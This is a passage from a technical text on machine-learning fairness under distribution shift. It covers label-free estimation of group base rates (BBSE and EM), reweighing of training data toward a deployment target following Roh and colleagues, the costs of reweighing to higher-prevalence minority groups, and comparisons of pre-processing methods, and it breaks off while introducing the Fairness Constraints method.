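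Roh and colleagues tested how precise the estimate of the deployment c must be, using synthetic data with a training c of about 0.36 and a deployment c of 60% of that, or about 0.22. They gave their method wrong values, from 10% to 70% of the training c. Accuracy was better than without pre-processing over the whole range, but fairness improved only when the specified value was above 30%, or about 0.11. The method therefore tolerated an underestimate of roughly 0.1 on this dataset. They tested overestimates only up to about 0.04. When a link has weakened, however, overestimating c is safer than underestimating it, because a target equal to the training value leaves the data unchanged.

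In their test on US income records, 1,000 deployment records gave an estimate of 0.140, against 0.147 in the full dataset. They also report that the estimate from only 100 records was close to the true value. That was partly luck, because with 50 people per group and the base rates of the running example, the standard error of ĉ is about 0.1, half the size of c.

The training value of c is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty when a team compares it with the deployment value. If it comes from 2,000 records split evenly, the margin on the difference between the two values is about ±0.06 instead of ±0.05. A team that repeats the comparison every month will eventually see a shift that isn't there. If nothing changes and the team draws a fresh sample each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 72% with 90% intervals and about 11% with 99% intervals.

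### Estimating base rates without labels

Teams often lack deployment labels when they most need them. Motta, Li and colleagues point out in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* that many drift detection methods are impractical because they rely on true labels. If the stable features assumption holds, however, a team can estimate each group's base rate from the classifier's predictions.

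Since TPR and FPR don't change under this assumption, a team can measure them on labelled data from the training population and observe the group's positive rate, r, in deployment. Rearranging the earlier formula for r gives the base rate:

b = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

We can estimate c without deployment labels using the classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. If it marks 38% of group 0 positive in deployment, that group's base rate is (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3. If it marks 50% of group 1 positive, that group's base rate is 0.5. The estimate of c is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

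This calculation is the two-class version of black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018. In general, BBSE tabulates how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true label, then inverts the table to find the label rates that would produce the observed predictions. Asiaee and Aryan apply it separately within each group. "Black-box" means the method uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works even when its scores are unreliable.

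The other standard method, expectation-maximization (EM), uses those scores. It starts from the training base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct each person's score for the current estimate of the base rate, by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the training ones.
2. Average the corrected scores over the group to get a new estimate of the base rate.

In the example, the training probability of a positive label in group 0 is 0.50 after a positive prediction and 0.06 after a negative one. Averaging these over the deployment sample, where 38% of predictions are positive, raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.23. Repeatedly correcting the scores and averaging again gives 0.25, then 0.26, and the estimate eventually converges to 0.30. The two methods agree here because the score takes only two values. With finer scores, EM can use the difference between borderline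 and clear cases, which BBSE discards.

EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. Suppose the model is overconfident and gives scores of 0.60 and 0.05 where 0.50 and 0.06 would be right. EM then estimates about 0.36 instead of the correct 0.30. BBSE still gives 0.30, because it relies on measured error rates. Asiaee and Aryan recommend EM for well-calibrated models and BBSE when the model may be wrong. A team using EM should check calibration within each group, since a model can be calibrated overall and still score one group too high.

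### How precise are label-free estimates?

Estimates without labels are noisier, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the positive rate r. An error of 0.03 in r becomes an error of 0.05 in the base rate when the difference is 0.6, and 0.15 when it is 0.2. The error bound that Asiaee and Aryan derive grows in the same way, so a weak classifier estimates base rates poorly.

In the running example, 500 unlabelled records per group give a 90% margin of about ±0.085 on c, compared with ±0.05 for the same number of labelled records, so it takes almost three unlabelled records to replace one labelled record. The unlabelled margin assumes that the team knows TPR and FPR exactly. If the team measured the FPR of group 0 as 0.22 instead of 0.20, the estimated base rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, and collecting more deployment records would not fix the error.

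In Asiaee and Aryan's tests on synthetic data, about 500 unlabelled records per group were enough for their threshold correction to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05. EM and BBSE performed almost identically. The test conditions were favourable, since the researchers generated the data to satisfy the stable features assumption and calibrated their models on labelled data from the training population.

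### What happens when features shift

Both estimators attribute any change in predictions to a change in base rates, so if the features have changed for another reason, they indicate a shift in the link that didn't happen. Suppose the base rate of group 0 stays at 0.2, but a new scanner raises the FPR in that group from 0.2 to 0.3. The classifier now marks 40% of the group positive, and BBSE estimates a base rate of 0.33. If group 1 hasn't changed, ĉ falls from 0.4 to 0.27. A team that adjusted its training data to match this estimate would be training for the wrong correlation. EM has the same problem, because it assumes that a given score is as strong a sign of illness as it was in training.

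The estimators can also miss a real change. Motta and colleagues simulated loan applications in which approval depended only on income before the shift, and on both income and age afterward. Their original classifier gave age almost no weight, so its predictions couldn't reveal that older applicants had become less likely to be approved than younger ones with the same income.

BBSE occasionally gives an impossible estimate. For example, if the classifier marked only 15% of group 0 positive, BBSE would give a base rate of −0.08. A value too far below zero to be sampling noise means that the old error rates no longer apply. EM always returns a value between 0 and 1, so it doesn't provide this warning.

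A small labelled sample is a better check. In the earlier example, where clinicians miss one in six cases in group 1, the classifier still marks 56% of that group positive. BBSE estimates a base rate of 0.6, while counting the recorded labels gives 0.5. The disagreement shows that the distribution of features given the recorded label has changed, but not which number to use. For predicting illness, 0.6 is right, but 0.5 correctly describes what the records will contain.

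Drift monitors are more useful for deciding when to estimate the link than for estimating it. Motta and colleagues describe label-free detectors that compare each new window or batch of data with a baseline, using statistical tests or distances between distributions. A detector that tracks only the classifier's pooled predictions can miss a dependence shift, so the team has to monitor each group separately. In the running example, the classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 marks 44% of the whole population positive both before and after the shift, because the fall in group 1 cancels the rise in group 0.

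Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, try to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. They identify regions of the feature space where a model is inaccurate and treats groups unequally, then track the share of new records that fall in those regions. If that share or a fairness measure worsens by more than a set threshold, they retrain the model. This can spare a team from retraining after every small change. But they designed the rule for covariate shift, and it doesn't estimate c. It also needs deployment labels if the fairness measure is equal opportunity.

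### Labels that arrive late or only for some people

Even when a team has deployment labels, they may not represent the population, because some outcomes take years to observe. Suppose the label is whether a person reoffends within two years, and the true base rates in two groups are 0.5 and 0.3. In each group, a quarter of those who reoffend do so in the first six months. A team that counts labels at six months and treats everyone else as negative gets base rates of 0.125 and 0.075, so ĉ is 0.05 instead of 0.2. Counting only people whose two years are over avoids this error, but the result then describes the population as it was at least two years ago.

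In lending and hiring, the decision determines who gets a label. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it lends to everyone the classifier marks positive, the share of accepted applicants who repay is b × TPR / r, not the base rate b. Predictive parity compares this share between groups. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, 80% of accepted applicants in group 1 repay and 63% in group 0, so ĉ is 0.17, while the true value is 0.2. With the classifier from the previous section that satisfied demographic parity in training, the shares would be 84% in group 1 and 54% in group 0, so ĉ would be 0.30.

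BBSE avoids this problem in deployment because it uses the predictions for all applicants. It still requires a TPR and FPR measured on data where rejected applicants also have labels, and a bank's historical records may not include those labels. The bank could instead accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and give their outcomes more weight. If it accepted 5% of them, each would count as 20 people. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. The classifier rejects 310 of the 500 applicants in group 0, so a 5% sample would provide labels for only about 16.

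### Unrecorded and small groups

All of these methods require knowing each person's group, which Asiaee and Aryan list as a limitation of theirs. Random errors in group membership make the link look weaker. If the groups are equal in size and a share e of each is recorded as belonging to the other, the measured gap is c × (1 − 2e). With 10% of people misrecorded, a true c of 0.4 appears as 0.32. A team with accurate training records and less accurate deployment records would therefore see a weaker link in deployment even if nothing had changed. The same happens if the team guesses group membership from names or addresses.

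Missing entries can distort the estimate further if they depend on the outcome. Suppose a fifth of the people with a positive label in group 1 decline to state their group, and everyone else answers. Group 1's measured base rate then falls from 0.5 to 0.44, which lowers ĉ from 0.2 to 0.14.

When one group is small, it determines the precision of the estimate. If group 0 makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records contains about 100 of its members. The 90% margin on ĉ grows from ±0.05 to ±0.08 with the normal approximation, and from ±0.12 to ±0.27 with Hoeffding. A team would have to label about 8,770 randomly sampled records to reach 877 people in that group. Sampling each group separately requires far fewer labels and doesn't bias ĉ, because c depends only on the rates within each group. But the team has to weight the groups by their true sizes when it calculates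 the overall label rate or ρ.

The normal approximation also becomes unreliable when a group has few positive or few negative labels. If none of 30 people has a positive label, the approximation gives a zero-width interval at 0, even though a group with a true base rate of 9% would produce a sample like this about one time in 17. For groups this small, an exact binomial interval for each base rate is safer.

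## Weakening the link in the training data

Once a team knows how strongly group and label are linked in deployment, it can adjust the training data before training a model, usually by giving each person a weight that depends only on their label and group. People in overrepresented combinations of label and group get lower weights, and people in underrepresented combinations get higher ones. Nobody's label or features change. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the best-known version, called reweighing.

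Any such method needs a target for the base-rate gap c. Reweighing sets the target to zero, so a person's group gives no information about their label in the weighted data. Roh and colleagues set it to the value of c in the deployment population. In the running example, c starts at 0.4 and their target is 0.2.

### Two sets of weights

Suppose the team wants to change c and nothing else about the table. It keeps group 1's share of the data, π, and the overall label rate, p, at their training values. For a target gap c*, the two base rates must then be

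b₁* = p + (1 − π) × c* and b₀* = p − π × c*.

These base rates determine the share of each cell, and a person's weight is the target share of their cell divided by its current share. With π = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the weights are:

| Cell | Training share | Share if c = 0 | Weight | Share if c = 0.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y=1, z=1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.833 |
| y=1, z=0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
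| y=0, z=1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| y=0, z=0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.875 |

Kamiran and Calders write the reweighing weight as P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z). The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of label y and group z would have if label and group were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted, so the gap is again 0.4. Each accepted man gets a weight of 0.75, the one rejected man 2, each accepted woman 1.5 and each rejected woman 0.667. The weighted acceptance rate is then 60% for both sexes, but the men's rate now depends heavily on the rejected man's record.

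A deployment target can also lie above the training value. If c had risen to 0.5, the base rates would be 0.65 and 0.15, and the weights, in the order of the table, would be 1.083, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.063. Positive cases in group 1 would count for more and those in group 0 for less, the reverse of what reweighing does. Roh and colleagues tested targets of up to 150% of the training value. Strengthening the link between sex and income in the training data can serve fairness because a model has to meet its fairness constraint in the population where people will use it.

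### What the weights assume

Under the stable features assumption, weights based on the deployment shares do more than correct the table. P(x | y, z) cancels from the ratio

P_deploy(x, y, z) / P_train(x, y, z) = P_deploy(y, z) / P_train(y, z).

The right-hand side is the weight. The weighted average loss on the training data therefore estimates the average loss in deployment, so a model that minimizes the first approximately minimizes the second. Reweighing instead produces a model for a population that may not exist, one in which group and label are unrelated.

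Matching c is a weaker requirement than matching the deployment table. If both base rates fall, to 0.45 and 0.05, c is still 0.4, so a method that uses only c leaves the data unchanged. Weights based on all four deployment shares would be 0.75, 0.25, 1.375 and 1.188, which is a large correction. A team with a reasonably large labelled sample can calculate the weights directly from the two estimated base rates. Roh's method is more useful when the sample is small, because it changes the data only as far as the uncertainty about c requires.

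### Roh's optimization

Roh and colleagues choose the new cell shares by solving an optimization problem. Write w for the original share of each cell and w′ for its new share, with subscripts for label and group in that order. They minimize

(w₁₁ − w′₁₁)² + (w₁₀ − w′₁₀)² + (w₀₁ − w′₀₁)² + (w₀₀ − w′₀₀)²

subject to four conditions:

- The new gap lies in an interval from α to β: α ≤ w′₁₁ / (w′₁₁ + w′₀₁) − w′₁₀ / (w′₁₀ + w′₀₀) ≤ β.
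- The overall label rate moves by at most γ_y: |w′₁₁ + w′₁₀ − P(y=1)| ≤ γ_y.
- The share of group 1 moves by at most γ_z: |w′₁₁ + w′₀₁ − P(z=1)| ≤ γ_z.
- The new shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The interval usually comes from the confidence interval for the deployment value of c. If the team knows that value exactly, α and β are equal. Roh and colleagues used tolerances of 0.1, which were larger than the actual changes in their test data. Tolerances of 0.2 and 0.3 gave similar trends.

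The tolerances allow the optimum to change the group sizes and the overall label rate. In the running example, with c fixed at 0.2 and tolerances of 0.1, the optimal weights are 0.80, 1.56, 1.20 and 0.91, slightly different from the solution in the table above. They shrink group 1 from 50% to 48.1% of the data and lower the overall label rate from 40% to 39.6%. The sum of squares falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0096, and nothing in the deployment data supports the change in group sizes. A team that knows the totals haven't changed should set the tolerances to zero.

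The condition on the gap makes the problem hard in general. Multiplying out the fractions turns its lower half into

w′₁₁w′₀₀ − w′₁₀w′₀₁ ≥ α × (w′₁₁ + w′₀₁) × (w′₁₀ + w′₀₀),

which contains products of unknowns. The set of tables that satisfy it is not convex, meaning that the average of two acceptable tables can be unacceptable. Suppose that in one population 80% of each group has a positive label and group 1 makes up 90% of the people. In another, 20% of each group has a positive label and group 1 makes up 10%. The gap is zero in both. In an equal mixture of the two, 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 0 have a positive label, so the gap is 0.48. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it means that an algorithm that improves a solution step by step could get stuck at one that isn't the best.

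Roh and colleagues deal with this through a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one that has a convex set of solutions:

1. Put the four new shares into a vector x, and introduce a 4 × 4 matrix X to stand for all the products of pairs of shares.
2. Rewrite the objective and the condition on the gap in terms of X and x. Both become linear.
3. The difficulty now sits in the requirement that X really contain those products, X = xxᵀ. Relax this to the requirement that X − xxᵀ be positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀ(X − xxᵀ)v is at least zero for every vector v.
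4. Express that condition as a single requirement on a 5 × 5 matrix built from X, x and the number 1. Standard convex solvers accept this form.
5. Read the new shares from the solution for x.

Step 3 admits matrices that don't contain the true products, so the relaxed problem can return shares whose gap lies outside the interval. Users should therefore recalculate c from the result. The relaxation is exact in the running example and was nearly exact in the paper's tests on synthetic data. In those tests, c was 0.3591 in the training data, and the adjusted data had gaps of 0.1796 and 0.0359 for targets of 0.1800 and 0.0360.

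They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the adjusted data and the test data, which reflects how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. For the larger shift, adjusting the data reduced the distance from 0.80 to 0.63. Even without any shift, the training and test samples were 0.44 apart.

Most teams can avoid the relaxation. If the group sizes are fixed, the denominators in the condition on the gap are constants. The condition is then linear, and an ordinary quadratic solver finds the exact answer. If the group sizes may vary a little, the team can solve the fixed-size problem for a range of sizes and keep the best result.

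### Limiting the change within each cell

In the basic method, everyone in a cell gets the same weight. Roh and colleagues offer an optional step to keep the adjusted data as close as possible to the original. It divides each cell in half, for example at the median of one feature, and tries different ways of splitting the cell's new total weight between the halves. For every combination of splits across the four cells, it draws a new dataset and calculates its Wasserstein distance from the original. It keeps the combination with the smallest distance. With eleven possible splits per cell, there are 14,641 combinations.

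On synthetic data, this step generally brought the adjusted data closer to the original, especially for targets far below the training value. But a team that wants to match deployment shouldn't aim for closeness to the training data. Equal weights within a cell preserve P(x | y, z), as the stable features assumption requires, while unequal weights distort it. If the step gave most of the weight in one cell to older patients, the model would learn from a population that resembles neither the training population nor the deployment population. The step makes more sense when a rule or a data owner requires minimal changes to a dataset.

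### Weights or resampling

A team can pass the weights to the training algorithm, which multiplies each person's loss by their weight, or it can create a new dataset by sampling people in proportion to their weights. Kamiran and Calders recommend sampling for algorithms that can't use weights directly. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) give k-nearest neighbours as an example in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, since it predicts from the most similar training records and would need substantial changes to use weights.

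For the 1,000 records in the running example, reweighing by sampling reduces the positive cases in group 1 from 300 to 200 and the negative cases in group 0 from 400 to 300. It increases the positive cases in group 0 from 100 to 200 and the negative cases in group 1 from 200 to 300. Kamiran and Calders propose two ways to choose which records to duplicate or drop. Uniform sampling chooses at random within each cell. Preferential sampling uses a preliminary model to rank people and chooses those closest to the border between positive and negative predictions. Their predictions are the easiest to change, but choosing them alters the distribution of features within a cell, as the optional step above also does.

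Roh and colleagues draw from the whole dataset with probabilities proportional to the weights. The cell sizes therefore vary by chance, and with 1,000 draws and a target of 0.2, the standard error of c in the new dataset is about 0.03. Drawing with replacement also leaves some people out. With the reweighing weights, a new dataset of the same size as the old one omits about 40% of the original records, mostly because of the random drawing, since equal weights would still omit 37%. Sampling a fixed number from each cell removes the variation in cell sizes, and weighting the records in training instead of resampling avoids both problems.

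A team that resamples should set aside its validation and test data first. Otherwise, copies of the same person's record can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model will look better than it is.

### How much information the weights cost

Unequal weights make estimates noisier, because the result depends more on the people with large weights. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

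n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For 10,000 records from the running example, reweighing leaves an effective sample of about 8,280. The target of 0.2 leaves about 9,500, because its weights are closer to 1. Neither loss would matter much to a team with a large dataset.

The loss is much greater when one cell is nearly empty. Suppose group 0 makes up a tenth of 10,000 records and has a base rate of 2%, while group 1 has a base rate of 40%. Group 0 then has only 20 positive cases, and reweighing gives each a weight of 18.1. The effective sample size for the whole dataset is still about 6,200, but for the 1,000 members of group 0 it is about 144. A flexible model can memorize those 20 cases, and an error in one of their labels counts about 18 times as much as it would without reweighing. Reweighing can't correct an empty cell, because there are no records to weight. Teams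 should therefore calculate the effective sample size for each group as well as overall, and check the largest weight.

### What the weights do to predictions

Weights that depend only on label and group change a model's scores in a simple way. Take everyone in one group who has the same features. If each positive case among them counts W(1, z) times and each negative case W(0, z) times, then the odds of a positive label in the weighted data are the original odds multiplied by W(1, z) / W(0, z). For reweighing, this factor equals the overall odds of a positive label divided by the group's own odds. Taking logarithms gives the identity in Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. The log-odds of every prediction in group g shift by

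logit P(y=1) − logit P(y=1 | z=g),

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Groups with above-average base rates shift down and groups with below-average base rates shift up. Ionescu and colleagues note that the identity holds in large samples for a logistic regression that has the right form, includes group membership as an input and has no penalty on its coefficients. Other models follow it approximately.

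In the running example, reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in group 1 by 0.667 / 1.5 = 0.444 and of everyone in group 0 by 2 / 0.75 = 2.667. A person in group 1 whose real risk in the training population is 60% now gets a score of 40%. If the model predicts a positive label when its score exceeds 0.5, this is equivalent to keeping the original scores and setting the threshold at 0.69 for group 1 and 0.27 for group 0. Weights for a target of 0.2 correspond to thresholds of 0.60 for group 1 and 0.37 for group 0. If c is 0.2 in deployment, with base rates of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0, the thresholds for that target give the fewest errors, and reweighing moves the thresholds too far.

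However, the model with the fewest errors isn't always the fairest. With the medical test from the earlier example, both sets of weights produce the classifier that follows the test in both groups. With a weaker test, which is positive for two-thirds of ill people and one-third of healthy people, the reweighed model still follows the test in both groups and errs 33.3% of the time in deployment. The model with a target of 0.2 marks everyone in group 0 negative, because even after a positive test a person there is more likely to be healthy than ill. Its error rate is lower, at 31.7%, but it misses every ill person in group 0. Matching the deployment link therefore doesn't replace the fairness constraint that Roh and colleagues apply afterward.

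### Who pays for reweighing

If a group's base rate is above average and its labels are correct, reweighing lowers the scores of people who are at higher risk. Ionescu and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulation. Studies on patient records had already found that reweighing can lead a model to underestimate risk for some groups, but bias in the records made the cause hard to isolate.

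They simulated datasets of 10,000 people, with an outcome that depended on three features and on membership of group A or group B. All labels were correct. The outcome's prevalence was always about 10% in group B and was 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population, which gave six conditions. For each condition, they generated 3,000 datasets, trained models with and without reweighing on 70% of the people, and tested them on the rest.

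The table shows the results for logistic regression when the group with the higher prevalence was the minority. The false positive rates aren't in the paper but follow approximately from its other figures.

| | Minority (13.5% prevalence), before | After | Majority (10% prevalence), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 12.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| False negative rate | 30.7% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 38.9% |
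| False positive rate | 3.8% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Reweighing improved the usual fairness measures. The gap in positive predictions fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But about three-quarters of the drop in the false negative gap came from the model missing more cases in the minority, about 82 more for every 10,000 members of that group.

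Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition and for all six types of model. In the minority, an increase in missed cases was nearly offset by a decrease in false alarms. Per 10,000 members, the model made about 154 fewer positive predictions, which added 82 missed cases and removed about 72 false alarms, so total errors rose by only about 10. Even accuracy calculated separately for the minority would hardly have shown the change, although for a disease a missed case usually matters more than a false alarm.

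Missed cases mostly moved from one group to the other. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 minority members, the model missed about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. When the minority had the lower prevalence, its false negative rate instead fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. People who think reweighing helps disadvantaged minorities probably have this second case in mind.

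Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighing as a demographic parity intervention because it makes label and group independent in the training data, but their results are closer to equalized odds. After reweighing, the two groups had nearly the same false negative rates and nearly the same false positive rates. A parity gap of about 2.1 points remained, so the predictions still depended on group. Equalized odds would leave the same gap, c × (TPR − FPR), when c is 0.035. Reweighing led the model to treat the same evidence in the same way in both groups, whose features had similar distributions given the label. Where those distributions differ, reweighing guarantees neither demographic parity nor equalized odds.

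### Why small groups move most

The log-odds identity explains why the drawback of reweighing depends on group size. Reweighing moves each group's prevalence toward the overall prevalence, which is weighted by group size and so is close to the larger group's. If prevalence is 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, and 10.7% overall, the minority's log-odds shift by −0.26 and the majority's by only +0.08. This is equivalent to raising the minority's threshold on the original scores from 0.50 to 0.57 and lowering the majority's to 0.48.

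| Group with the higher prevalence | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of the population | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| Majority (80%) | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The damage depends both on the size of the shift and on how many of a group's positive cases have scores just above the threshold, since people whose scores are far from it keep the same prediction. This is why the two conditions with equal groups gave different results despite similar shifts.

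The pattern also held for the other models, including a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. The false negative rate of a higher-prevalence minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For the decision tree, the false negative rates in the two groups were only 0.3 points apart without reweighing, and reweighing opened a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. A method that adjusts for a difference in base rates can create unfairness if the model wasn't using that difference.

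Roh's optimization puts even more of the change on small groups. If group sizes are fixed and the overall label rate can vary, changing c through the smaller group's base rate adds less to the least-squares objective because it affects fewer records. When group 0 makes up a tenth of the data, about 99% of the change falls on its base rate. Keeping the overall label rate fixed reduces this to 90%. If the majority's base rate is the one that changed in the deployment sample, the optimized data will have the right c but the wrong base rates.

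The simulation is a limited guide to practice. The features were independent of group membership, so the models could tell the groups apart only because group was one of their inputs. Many hospitals avoid using race as an input, in which case the effect of reweighing would depend on how well other features predict race. Ionescu and colleagues also tested only one threshold, 0.5, and used no real data. The direction of the shift follows from the mathematics, but the figure of 82 cases applies only to populations like the simulated one.

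### When the labels are wrong

The argument so far assumes that the recorded labels are correct, but Kamiran and Calders developed reweighing for data whose labels may be wrong. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau trains a model on past hiring decisions in which companies systematically favoured white men for senior positions. In another, several interviewers survey hospital patients, and one records anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region seem more anxious. A model that reproduces these labels accurately also reproduces their mistakes. The test labels contain the same mistakes, so lower measured accuracy is not an objection to reweighing.

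Ionescu and colleagues make the same point about their own results, using postpartum depression as an example. If a minority truly has a higher prevalence and its cases are recorded, reweighing causes the model to miss more of those cases. But ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened and treated, so the records may undercount their cases. If so, the group appears to have a low prevalence, and reweighing raises its scores, bringing them closer to the true risk.

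Reweighing moves a group's prevalence only as far as the overall recorded average, so it can't fully correct an undercount when the group's true prevalence is above that average. Suppose the true prevalence is 13.5% in a minority that makes up a fifth of the population and 10% in the majority, and that clinicians record all of the majority's cases but only half of the minority's. The minority's recorded prevalence is then 6.75%, and the overall recorded prevalence is 9.35%. Reweighing multiplies the minority's recorded odds by about 1.4, but restoring its true prevalence would take a factor of about 2.2.

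Taking the target base rates from the deployment site doesn't avoid the problem. If clinicians there also miss half of the minority's cases, the labelled sample gives the wrong base rates, and the adjusted data will match the records instead of the patients. A team that suspects an undercount can have specialists examine a random sample from each group, including people with no recorded diagnosis, and use the base rates from that sample as its target. This corrects the number of positive cases, but the undetected cases remain in the training data as negatives, so the stable features assumption still fails.

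The law can also be a reason to weaken an accurate link. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments. If such support is more common in some ethnic groups, using ethnicity as a proxy makes the bank's predictions more accurate, but it is illegal. They also cite the European Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though male drivers had more accidents. Lawmakers and courts have accepted the extra errors in such cases. It is much harder to justify missing more cases of an illness in one group to make the rates look equal, because the aim of diagnosis is to find everyone who is ill.

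Ionescu and colleagues conclude that reweighing suits situations where positive predictions should be equally common across groups and there is evidence that bias has produced too many in one group and too few in another. This rule is sensible, and it requires the team to find such evidence. A difference in recorded base rates is not evidence of bias by itself, because real differences and recording errors can produce the same four-cell table.

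### What to check before and after

Before using reweighing, a team should look at the size and base rate of each group and calculate the shift in log-odds, which takes a minute and shows who is likely to lose. It should then train the model with and without the weights and compare these figures for each group on the same unweighted test data:

- the false negative rate, together with the number of missed cases per 10,000 members
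- the false positive rate and the number of false alarms
- the rate of positive predictions
- the share of people with a positive prediction who really have a positive label

When the gap between groups narrows, the team should work out how much of the change came from better results in one group and how much from worse results in the other. Ionescu and colleagues divide the rise in one group's false negative rate by the total reduction in the gap. In their simulation, this share was 74% when the higher-prevalence group was the minority and 15% when it was the majority.

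When the deployment population has different base rates, the test data need weights as well, because unweighted test data from the training population only measure performance on that population. With the deployment weights, the same test records can be used to estimate the rate of positive predictions and the overall error rate in deployment, provided that the stable features assumption holds. Weighting doesn't change the false negative and false positive rates within each group, because everyone with the same label and group has the same weight.

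### Reweighing compared with other pre-processing

Reweighing is one of several ways to change training data for fairness. The simplest is to delete the sensitive attribute, but Kamiran and Calders found that this doesn't always remove discrimination from the predictions, because other features can reveal the group. In their experiments, "massaging", which changes the labels of selected people, and preferential sampling reduced discrimination with the least loss of accuracy. Both methods act mainly on borderline cases.

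Two recent benchmarks compare reweighing with methods that transform the data more heavily. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, tested it alongside three of these:

- Learned fair representations replace each record with a new description that should hide the person's group.
- The disparate impact remover edits feature values so that their distributions match across groups.
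- Optimized pre-processing changes features and labels at random, within limits on how much any record may change.

On the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, reweighing reduced the gap in base rates from 0.195, 0.135 and 0.075, respectively, to zero. The weights are designed to do this, so the result confirms only that the software works. Optimized pre-processing left gaps of about 0.05. Learned fair representations reduced the gap but distorted the labels severely, cutting the number of positive labels in COMPAS from 2,795 to 161 and making every label in German Credit positive. The disparate impact remover showed no effect, but this is weak evidence about the method because it changes features and the gap is measured only from labels.

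The comparison of trained models is more informative but narrower. Oldfield and colleagues present it only for logistic regression on Adult, with and without reweighing. With reweighing, most fairness measures stayed closer to zero across decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was about the same. Given the simulation results above, some group may still have lost out despite the similar accuracy.

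Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, ran a larger comparison in an unusual setting, training models on synthetic records generated under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit each individual's influence on the data. They used four datasets, three types of model, twelve levels of privacy and 20 random repetitions. Reweighing was the most consistent of the three pre-processing methods they tested. It mainly improved demographic parity, did little for equal opportunity, and reduced accuracy somewhat. Learned fair representations brought the groups closer together but reduced accuracy far more, and on COMPAS they sometimes eliminated one of the two labels entirely. The disparate impact remover had little effect on the trained models in this setting, which is stronger support for the doubts about it than the label measure provided.

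When Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored methods on fairness and predictive performance combined, the better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons. They suggest that adjusting predictions is more robust than learning from reweighted noisy data. The result may not carry over to ordinary training data, which lacks this noise.

Sohn and colleagues give a theoretical reason to be wary of the heavier methods. They measure dependence by the strongest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the sensitive attribute. A model's prediction is one such function, so it can't depend on the attribute more than the features do. Making all the features independent of group therefore guarantees parity but removes more information than necessary. A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex in many ways that have no bearing on pneumonia,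 and erasing them all may damage the image without making the diagnosis any fairer. Reweighing is milder because it removes only the link between group and label, but it also removes too much if a team sets c to zero when its deployment value is 0.2.

Neither benchmark tests the effect of that mistake. Both evaluate models on records from the same population as the original training data, and neither includes a method that tries to match c to its value in deployment. Their results support choosing reweighing over learned fair representations or the disparate impact remover, but don't show whether to remove a link completely or adjust it to its new strength.

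## Training with a fairness constraint on the adjusted data

After adjusting the data, Roh and colleagues use in-processing, which builds a fairness requirement into training, because the adjustment alone doesn't make a model fair.

In *FairBatch* (2020), Roh, Lee and colleagues found that reweighing alone removed only part of the demographic parity violation. They tested ordinary reweighing with logistic regression on data without any shift. On Adult, it reduced their measure of the violation from 0.125 to 0.052, while their own in-processing method reduced it to 0.010. Reweighing also raised the equal opportunity violation on the same dataset from 0.054 to 0.134.

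### The two steps in order

The full procedure in the 2023 paper runs as follows:

1. Estimate c in the deployment population and draw a new training dataset to match it, as described in the previous two sections.
2. Train a fresh model on the new dataset with an in-processing method.

The resampling happens once, before training. The in-processing method receives an ordinary dataset and needs no information about the shift, so a team can use almost any such method. Roh and colleagues tested three that work in quite different ways.

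### Fairness Constraints: a penalty in the loss

A linear classifier such as logistic regression draws a boundary through the space of features and predicts a positive label for everyone on one side of it. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, measure unfairness by the covariance between a person's group and their signed distance from the boundary, d, which is positive on the side of positive predictions:

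covariance = average of (z − π) × d = π(1 − π) × (d̄₁ − d̄₀).

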